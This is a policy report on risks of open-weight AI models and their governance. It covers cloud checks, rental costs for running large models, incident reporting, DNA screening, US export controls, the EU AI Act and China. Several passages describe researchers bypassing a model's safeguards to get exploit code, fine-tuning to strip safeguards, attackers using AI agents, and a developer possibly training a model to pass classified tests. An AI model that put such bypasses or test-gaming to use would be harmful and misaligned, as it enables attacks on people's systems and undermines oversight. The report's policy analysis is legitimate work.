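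Tse and colleagues want hosting sites to take over some of the customer checks that developers can no longer make. This would slow casual misuse. But a verified user can pass the files on, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. A site that tightened its rules would also lose some uploaders to less strict sites.

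### Companies that serve open models

Many people use an open-weight model by sending requests to a company that runs it for them, without ever downloading it. That company may be the developer or an unrelated business. Either way, it can monitor use, add filters and close accounts, just as the provider of a closed model can.

Few of these companies have the same reasons to do so. A company serving dozens of other developers' models competes largely on price and speed, and it won't get the bad publicity if one of those models is used in an attack. Some promise not to keep customers' requests, which protects confidential data but leaves no log to review. Tse and colleagues argue that hosting services need their own safety procedures because the developer's controls don't come with the weights. They also say it is unsettled who is responsible for harm done with a modified model.

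Even so, a shared service can be cheaper than a private copy, so a careless criminal may well use one even though its operator could monitor them. Requiring operators to keep logs for a limited period would catch some of these people, though anyone who read about the rule could move to a service abroad or to a private copy.

### Who can run a trillion-parameter model?

How easily someone can switch to a private copy depends first on memory. The memory that a model's weights take up, in bytes, is

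parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, but users can round the numbers to 8 or 4 bits, though this usually makes the model somewhat worse. At 4 bits each, a trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes, so a user needs at least seven accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold them.

| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | 80-gigabyte accelerators |
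|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | 7 |
| 120 billion | 4 | 60 GB | 1 |
| 30 billion | 4 | 15 GB | 1, or a good consumer graphics card |

These are minimums, because the model also needs memory for the text it is working on. That memory use grows over a long task, and seven accelerators leave only 60 gigabytes for it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, presumably in part because a commercial service has to answer many people quickly, but a single attacker willing to wait longer for answers could manage with fewer.

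These requirements are partly why Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. They would be right if people had to buy the hardware, because seven accelerators at an assumed $25,000 each would cost $175,000 without a server.

But people can rent accelerators. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour each, eight of them, a common number in one server, would cost $24 an hour, or $480 for a 20-hour attack. Moonshot's 64 would cost $3,840 for the same period. A ransomware gang can afford either, and so can many individuals. Renting therefore undermines the claim for *running* a model. The claim holds up better for *modifying* one, since retraining all the weights takes several times as much memory as running the model, along with skill and good data. However, one capable group can do that work and post the result for everybody else.

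The skill needed to set up the servers will remain an obstacle for longer than the cost of renting them, but probably not much longer. Setting up software on rented machines is ordinary engineering that current models are good at helping with.

### Falling costs and smaller models

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI research. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the fall at about 47% per quarter since 2023. For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

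If the cost of a private attack fell at that rate, one that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. There is good reason to expect a slower fall, because Epoch AI measured performance in mathematics, science and games of skill, not hacking, and looked for the cheapest way to reach each score. In its example, both models were closed. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it appears, partly because frontier models are also rapidly getting cheaper at any given level of performance. That reasoning works for a customer comparing prices, but someone who wants to avoid a log has a reason to pay more for an open model.

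Smaller models weaken the hardware barrier more directly than lower prices do, because they can remove the need to rent hardware at all. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several general measures. AISI estimated that the best open models of any size trailed by four to seven months in hacking. Subtracting AISI's figure from a full year suggests that the hardware barrier might hold back an ordinary user for another five to eight months after a large open model reaches some ability. This estimate is crude because it mixes hacking with general ability, and a small model that does well on exam questions may still lose track of a long attack. But the barrier looks temporary for any fixed level of ability, however large the newest models become.

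### Cloud providers and customer checks

An attacker who runs a model on rented accelerators avoids the model's developer, but the cloud company can still see some of the activity. It knows which account rented the machines, how the customer paid, what hardware they used and for how long, and it can see where the machines send traffic. It doesn't normally look at what is running on them, so it may not be able to tell an attacker's model from a hospital's.

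Cloud companies mostly learn about abuse from complaints. A victim traces an attack to an internet address, and the company that owns the address finds and closes the account that used it. Identity checks would also give investigators a person to look for.

The US Commerce Department proposed such checks in January 2024. American cloud companies would verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who were training large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. They would not have to report a customer who only downloads a finished model and runs it, because that customer isn't training anything.

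Rules limited to foreigners also require companies to work out who is foreign. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's strongest models, and the company disabled them for all its customers because it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A cloud company that checked nationality when people opened an account would avoid such a shutdown, but it would have to check its American customers too.

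Identity checks would require millions of legitimate cloud customers to hand over identity documents, and the companies holding them would become attractive targets for thieves. Journalists and dissidents sometimes have good reasons not to tell a cloud company who they are. Inspecting what customers run would be far more intrusive than checking their identities, and would take away the privacy that leads many organisations to choose open weights.

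Automatically flagging suspicious customers wouldn't work well either, because attackers are rare. Suppose a million customers rent hardware that can run these models from a cloud company, and 100 of them are planning attacks. A test that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts would be correct. The company would have to investigate thousands of innocent customers or ignore most of the alerts.

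A narrower rule seems more defensible. Cloud providers would verify only customers who rent enough accelerators to run a very large model, keep the records for a fixed time, and release them only when there is evidence of a crime. Most customers would be unaffected. The rule would still miss people who use stolen identities, front companies, foreign clouds or their own machines, and it would cover less each year as smaller models improve. It would barely hinder states, the attackers who most clearly count as well-resourced.

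### Threat intelligence and incident reports

The developer of a closed model can notice an attack from its own records. The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic described people using Claude for autonomous operations that included reconnaissance and data theft. The developer of an open model has no such records for private copies, so the evidence has to come from victims, security companies and whatever the attackers leave behind.

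Attackers sometimes leave records of their AI use on their own computers. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses how attackers work with AI, using logs of prompts that Cisco's security researchers collected from attackers' machines. The logs came from tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which rely on models in the cloud, but the researchers didn't need a provider's help to get them. Someone running a local model might leave similar files. If investigators also recovered the model itself, the methods for tracing a model's ancestry could show which release it came from.

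Without such a find, it is hard to link an attack to a model. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that a user can disable watermarks and run the model without logging its activity. He proposes that governments and companies share intelligence on AI-driven attacks quickly and through established channels. Tse and colleagues suggest that providers of closed models study how people misuse their services, and that defenders assume similar misuse is happening on private copies. This should work for crude, common attacks, but it would mislead defenders about groups that avoid hosted services, because those groups may behave differently.

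Evidence of misuse of open models is therefore patchy. The clearest case is outside hacking and biology. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite research that identified language models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. De Gregorio reports that by early 2025, sellers on criminal forums were offering models built for attacks and designed to run on private infrastructure. In August 2026, researchers found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. No published case shows an open-weight model contributing to a biological attack, or carrying out a major attack from start to finish that its user couldn't have managed without it.

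This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the public record is surely biased toward closed models, the only ones whose use leaves records with a provider. As a hypothetical example, if 100 AI-assisted attacks were split evenly between closed models and private copies of open ones, and investigators identified the model in 40% of the first group and 4% of the second, the public record would contain 20 cases involving closed models and two involving open ones. A reader would wrongly conclude that attackers strongly prefer closed models.

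Counting all attacks avoids this problem but doesn't show which model was involved. In early October, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cited an Epoch AI analysis indicating that cyber incidents had been flat since the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Later that month, companies disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began calling it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise, but he also sees the strain on incident responders as a sign that the system is working. Disclosures are an ambiguous measure because they rise when defenders find more flaws, which is what they should be doing before open models catch up.

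Incident reports would be more useful for monitoring if they recorded whether investigators found model files or prompt logs, whether the attacker used a hosted service, and how confident the investigators were in identifying the model. They could also include cases where investigators looked for a model and couldn't identify one, which would give some idea of how many private copies the current record misses. Companies are often reluctant to publish details of a break-in, so a confidential channel would probably collect more information than a public one.

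Reporting is still slower than the attacks. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that one financially motivated attacker used a group of autonomous agents to do this. A report written the following week can warn later victims, but it comes too late for the first victim, which has to rely on its own defences.

### Screening DNA orders

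Many biological projects require DNA ordered from a company, which can check both the sequence and the customer before shipping. Hacking has no equivalent checkpoint. This screening applies whether the customer planned the work with an open model, a closed model or a textbook, so it works against misuse of private copies of a model without anyone monitoring them. It can also stop harm before it occurs, unlike most responses to a cyberattack already under way.

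For years American suppliers of synthetic DNA screened orders voluntarily. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that makes screening a condition of federal research money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists the main requirements. Anyone receiving federal funds for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the individual letters of a sequence), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The 2024 framework that the policy replaced called for screening over stretches of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

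The new policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. Newly sold machines must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST approves. NIST will test screeners and suppliers itself, whereas the old system relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

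*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomes it but finds some of the wording vague. The largest gap is that the policy covers only people who take federal money, so a private laboratory or an individual can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. NTI notes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, which puts responsible suppliers at a disadvantage. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market, and two bipartisan bills are before Congress.

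Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins raises other limits in the same account. Benchtop machines already in laboratories are exempt, and the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy them back. People can also alter an organism without ordering synthetic DNA. The rules apply only in the United States, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks access to the American market could persuade foreign suppliers to screen anyway, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

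Even good screening will be incomplete. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If the second figure applied only to suppliers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a randomly chosen supplier would be caught about 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). People with bad intentions would avoid the suppliers likely to catch them if they could, so Monrad and colleagues also want enough uncertainty about which suppliers might let an order through. Reporting also helps, because an agency that receives reports from many suppliers might notice a pattern that isn't visible in one supplier's orders.

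Screeners will also have to keep up with biological design tools. NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences, which may not closely resemble anything on a list of known dangers.

Gronvall regards screening as one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and for hospitals' preparation for a pandemic, natural or otherwise. Her case for these other measures is strongest where screening comes too late. The policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, about ten months from now, and NIST's part depends on funding it may not get. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months between closed and open models in hacking. Nobody has established that the lag is the same in biology, but if it is, anyone will be able to download the equivalent of today's best closed models in that field before the policy takes full effect.

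## What American and European law can restrict

DNA screening applies to what someone does with a model after its release. Governments can also act on the model itself, by stopping a developer from publishing dangerous weights or by requiring tests first. American law does very little of this for open-weight models. The federal government twice chose not to restrict published weights, and the voluntary reviews it set up in 2026 began with an exemption for them. European law requires developers of the most advanced models, open-weight or not, to assess the models' risks before release, but lets them decide whether to publish the weights.

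### American policy before 2026

In July 2024, NTIA assessed the marginal risk of open weights and concluded that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights" for the time being, according to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It recommended continued monitoring for evidence of unacceptable risks, not monitoring of users.

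NTIA recognised that people can keep sharing a model after Hugging Face removes it. The French company Mistral had published Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, where users pass files directly to one another, so there was no central copy to delete. Waiting for evidence before restricting models can therefore work only if the government gets that evidence before a dangerous model is released. Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives some warning, but the government would have to act on it within months.

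The Biden administration issued an export rule on model weights in January 2025. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the rule created a new control category for certain closed weights and excluded published ones. The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* adds that the rule also excluded any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if its training exceeded that threshold.

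This made sense for a single export, since restricting a model achieves little when people can download a stronger one free. But it let a foreign developer loosen American controls by publishing a stronger model, just as a rival's release can loosen DeepSeek's policy.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which had also capped chip exports country by country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the administration's explanation that the rule "stifled American innovation".

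### The June 2026 order and the shutdown

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary reviews of frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access to both, and Anthropic disables them worldwide |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts selected partners using Mythos 5 |
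| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 4 August | The White House shows companies its review framework, which exempts American open-weight models |
| 13 August | The press reports a plan to include open-weight models that reach the frontier |
| 13 October | The framework is still unpublished |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. The Commerce Department's order to suspend access applied to every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

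The concern came from Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot's open-weight series, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the government shut down a monitored service over an ability that people could already get from a private copy of an open-weight model.

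Anthropic then trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Commerce lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them. The order was heavy-handed, but it showed how much more control a government has over a hosted model than over published weights. Anthropic withdrew the model, changed a safeguard for every user and restored access in under three weeks.

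An essay in Lawfare took the episode as evidence against two assumptions in American policy. One is that the United States can keep most of the economic gains from AI by denying its best models to rivals. The other is that it can't risk regulating AI at home because China won't do the same.

### The voluntary reviews

The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a separate process. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this using classified tests. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The government and the developer then choose early users together, aiming to protect critical infrastructure.

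The order's tests cover only cyber capabilities, so it would give nobody a reason to review a model that is mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. This gap is serious for open-weight models because the case for a check before release is strongest for biological capabilities.

The order also states that nothing in its section on these reviews authorises compulsory licensing for publishing or releasing a model, but this leaves Commerce's export powers intact. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because the framework is backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Within ten days of signing the order, the government had used such controls. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

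CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the detailed framework was ready. Companies saw it the next day. People familiar with the framework said it wouldn't apply to open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) added that officials might review open models later if their capabilities jumped. Within ten days, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier.

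The original exemption for open models was hard to justify. Open models were generally weaker than the best closed ones, and a capability threshold would already have let the weaker ones through. The exemption therefore made a difference only for open models that crossed the threshold, which are the ones most in need of review. Including them is an improvement, but the framework covers American developers, so it would still miss the strongest open-weight models, which are Chinese.

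The White House has also kept the text secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the text published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. CBS News reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported the same on 13 October. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and says it is still unclear which models it covers.

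Keeping the tests classified makes sense because a developer could train a model to do well on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the list of who has to take part. While the text stays private, a developer planning an open release has to ask officials whether it is covered, and a small company may not know whom to ask. In December 2026, the public record on open weights therefore consists of an executive order that creates no compulsory licence and press reports of a plan to include the strongest models in a voluntary review.

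### What export law can reach

It isn't clear that Commerce had the power to issue its June order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on military-intelligence uses in specific countries, including China and Russia. The order, however, covered foreigners from every country.

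Commerce also treated using a model over the internet as exporting it, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The Harvard Law Review essay compares a model's answers with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the original source code from it. By the same reasoning, the chance that someone could distil a model from its answers doesn't make every answer a transfer of the model. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but a court may never settle the question now that Commerce has lifted the controls.

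According to the essay, access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology, so the Commerce Department has a better case for controlling a private transfer of weights than for controlling a chatbot. If the developer publishes the weights, that case becomes weak again, because the export regulations exclude software that is already widely available to the public.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work for open-weight models, "but only at the right chokepoints", because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. A licence works best when one identifiable company supplies another and the government can stop the next delivery. A popular open model has a huge number of recipients, any of whom can pass it on without asking the developer. Officials must therefore control something earlier or scarcer, such as weights that are still private, access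 to a hosted service, or the chips used for training.

The Commerce Department could try to require developers to get an export licence before posting dangerous weights online. It did something similar in 2020 for the files used to 3D-print guns, which it kept under export control even when people posted them online. But posting a model makes it available in every country at once, so Commerce couldn't approve it for Canada and refuse it for China. It would have to allow or refuse the release for everyone, including American users, so the export licence would in effect be a licence to publish.

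An article in Just Security raises further objections to export controls on open models. Developers would have to check every user's identity, which would destroy open access, and American innovation would suffer. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States. The article recommends deciding model by model instead. These objections are strong against controls on open models in general, but weaker against a rule confined to the few models that fail a test for severe danger, because ending open access to those models would be the rule's purpose.

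### Free speech

A licence to publish would also raise a constitutional problem, because American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they speak. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged an export rule that required a licence to post encryption code. A federal appeals panel sided with him in 1999, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. In 2001 a third court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the government may regulate what code does even when the code also expresses ideas.

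Model weights fit these precedents poorly. Programmers can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but people can't learn much by reading weights directly, and nobody writes them by hand. Researchers do publish weights, however, to share their results and let others check them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

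This seems sensible, because a court could otherwise strike down the whole system after it had taken years to build. The Supreme Court set out some of the protections in a 1965 case about film censorship. A censor must decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal, and bear the burden of proof. An agency that licensed weights on this basis would need a short deadline and published criteria. Washington would probably struggle to defend its August framework if it made the framework compulsory but kept it secret.

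Sanctions on foreign models would face a related limit. The president can use emergency powers to restrict many dealings with foreign companies, but the Berman Amendment bars using them against "informational materials". Two federal judges relied on it in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A developer or user of Chinese weights could argue that the weights are also informational materials, although no court has decided whether they are.

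The government could instead let developers publish freely and hold them liable for harm. In 2024 California's legislature passed a version of this, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, but the governor vetoed it. De Gregorio argues that such standards favour closed models, because the developer of an open model can't see or control what users do. That is a fair objection to a duty to supervise users, but a less convincing one to a duty to test before release, which both kinds of developer can carry out.

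Hacking is just as illegal with a downloaded model as with a hosted one, and the June executive order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. When the attacker used a downloaded model, however, prosecutors have to find them without a provider's records.

### Chips, overseas computing and distillation

The United States applies most of its pressure on Chinese open-weight models before they are trained. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chips are much easier to control than weights because few companies can make the best ones, a developer needs thousands of them to train a frontier model, and chips, unlike weights, can't be copied as files. A shortage of chips limits the size of the models a developer can train and the number of experiments it can run beforehand.

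A Chinese developer can avoid some of these restrictions by renting chips in a data centre in another country. The chips never enter China, and under Commerce's older advice, using them remotely isn't an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which was pending in Congress in June 2026, would give Commerce authority over such access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers didn't think the department already had that authority. The dispute over Fable 5 could affect Chinese open models indirectly, because if a court accepted that remote access counts as an export, Commerce could try to apply the same reasoning to rented chips.

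Limits on distillation are meant to keep competitors from copying a closed model's abilities. Distilling a model requires sending it a huge number of questions, so the provider can look for unusual patterns and close the accounts, but the developer can spread the questions over many accounts. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Anthropic has often warned of laboratories such as DeepSeek extracting its models' abilities in this way.

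MacCarthy writes that some administration officials suggested imposing export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Retaliation might deter a developer that wants American customers, but a criminal who already has a copy of the model is unlikely to stop using it because of a trade sanction. Blocking distillation does more for security because it can delay the next model.

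Reuters reported in November 2026 that the limits on chips, overseas computing and distillation were delaying Chinese releases. If so, the limits are helping defenders without restricting anybody's right to publish. A two-month delay on top of a five-month lag would give organisations 40% more time to fix their systems. The effect is hard to see in AISI's results because Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared within the period expected from the older lag. Chinese developers might have caught up faster without the limits, or the delays may have affected other models more.

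The limits also become less effective over time. Training the same capability takes less compute as methods improve, so a developer with a fixed supply of chips will eventually reach it. The limits are better suited to delaying a capability than to keeping it out of circulation.

### What the EU asks of open models

The EU AI Act places four basic duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two, and those based outside the EU are also exempt from appointing a representative there.

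De Gregorio finds the meaning of "free and open-source" in the Act ambiguous. A strict reading might require developers to publish their training data, which would disqualify Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, while a loose reading might let risky models escape scrutiny. The article that grants the exemption requires developers to publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and to release it under a licence that lets people use, change and share it. It doesn't require them to publish the training data. A model under the MIT licence can therefore qualify, while one whose licence restricts its use may not.

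The answer makes little difference for the models that matter most here, because the exemptions don't cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act ties this risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the withdrawn American export rule.

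A common estimate of the operations used in training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek-V3, which the company released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Yet DeepSeek built R1 on top of this model, and R1's abilities alarmed policymakers in early 2025. The European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities, but somebody has to notice them first.

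The threshold can also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice for these models, assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and want the Commission to raise it or also consider capabilities. De Gregorio makes a similar proposal. A test of dangerous capabilities would serve both purposes better than a count of operations, but would cost much more to run.

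### The Code of Practice

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Code describes one way to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show how. Every signatory must examine four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's December policy covers nearly the same risks.

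A signatory first writes a safety framework. In it, the signatory sets tiers of risk, explains which tiers it considers acceptable, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. The signatory also estimates when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. These estimates could help governments prepare for open releases, since they would come before the model exists. The signatory must confirm the framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market.

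Before release, the signatory identifies the model's risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. To assess an open-weight model honestly, the signatory would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards. Training the model to refuse more requests then shouldn't make an unacceptable risk acceptable, and the signatory might have to keep the weights private.

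The chapter also calls for work after release, much of which depends on the developer still having some control over the model. De Gregorio, who studied an earlier draft of the Code, points out that measures to secure unreleased weights do nothing once the developer publishes them, and that monitoring after release can't cover private copies. The developer can still follow public research and incident reports, and reassess the model when somebody finds a new way to misuse it.

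The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, but doesn't need the office's approval to publish. The skills of the office's staff are especially important because they have to spot a bad assessment before the model is released, which can't be undone. The chairs wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and recommended hiring technical experts faster and at higher pay.

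### Reaching a developer outside Europe

The Act applies when a developer makes a model available in the EU, wherever the developer is based. De Gregorio gives publishing it on Hugging Face as one way to do this. A Chinese laboratory that posts a model with systemic risk for anyone to download therefore has the same duties as a French one, even without an office in Europe.

Enforcing those duties is harder. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives the Commission leverage over a company that sells a hosted service to European businesses, but a laboratory with no European customers or assets might ignore a fine. The Commission's main proposal to amend the Act, the "digital omnibus" of November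 2025, focused on delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, rather than on these duties for models.

The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could work on a hosted model much as the American shutdown did in June, but for an open-weight model it would affect only the copies the developer still offers.

People who modify a model mostly fall outside these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally count as developers only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Fine-tuning a model like DeepSeek-V3 on 300 million tokens, roughly the length of the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, would take about one fifty-thousandth of the original computing power. Someone could therefore remove a model's safeguards and publish the result without taking on any of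 the original developer's duties under the Act.

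## China's choices and the prospects for international agreement

American and European rules give governments leverage over developers with staff, customers or assets in their jurisdictions, but the developers of the strongest open-weight models are in China. All the open models in AISI's cyber comparisons between July and December 2026 were Chinese. If the United States had banned open release in spring 2026, people could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro that November.

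American officials have considered acting against Chinese models directly. An essay in Lawfare says the options under debate include making companies liable for hosting the models, and quotes Bessent's remark that sanctions are "on the table". Such measures might keep American businesses away from the models, but only Beijing can stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) says Beijing certainly could do so, by law or by other means. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, infers that Chinese officials didn't see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

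### What China gains from open weights

President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. He urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as CNAS quotes him, but also called for laws, technological monitoring, and early warning and emergency systems to keep AI secure.

Webster thinks some people misread the first remark as a decision to keep publishing whatever the risk. Xi offered four views on AI. The first was about openness and the second about security and controllability, and he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Chinese leaders have paired development with security since at least 2014. Webster concludes that the government wants both and hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

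Open release has brought China users and influence. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, the most of any model family. Luong describes a loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements and then to more adoption. Webster adds that people who build on Qwen may also buy Alibaba's cloud services, and that DeepSeek's fame showed start-ups how an open release can attract investors and talent.

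Openness also helps with China's shortage of chips, because a developer that publishes its weights doesn't have to serve every user itself. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). Published weights let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the leading models. They also let ministries, banks and the armed forces run a model offline, where no supplier can cut them off. A product director at Z.AI told an interviewer that the company had to be open to enter the American market, because Americans wouldn't accept a Chinese company's API.

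These commercial reasons don't apply equally to every company. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. It resumed publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8, but now seeks a share of the revenue from companies that host them. Chinese companies could therefore close their best models without any order from Beijing.

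### What might make Beijing restrict releases

Webster considers it unlikely that the Communist Party will restrict open models once dissidents start using them, though foreigners often suggest it will. Anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to pass several identity checks and use monitored platforms, whether or not a model helped them.

He takes cyberattacks more seriously. Criminals could turn a Chinese model against Chinese systems, and a disaster linked to one could damage the country's reputation, as the Covid pandemic did. But China was already vulnerable to American espionage and sabotage, and an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model. A Z.AI engineer similarly told Cheung and Wang that few people can run the largest models at a threatening scale, and that the United States can but has better models of its own. The engineer's argument underestimates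 criminals, who can rent enough hardware to sustain a long attack for a few hundred dollars.

Webster asked in August whether officials would accept an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Three months later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. Officials may not have known how capable the model was, since AISI's results came out after the weights. Either way, a Chinese company was still able to release a model with the level of capability that alarmed Washington.

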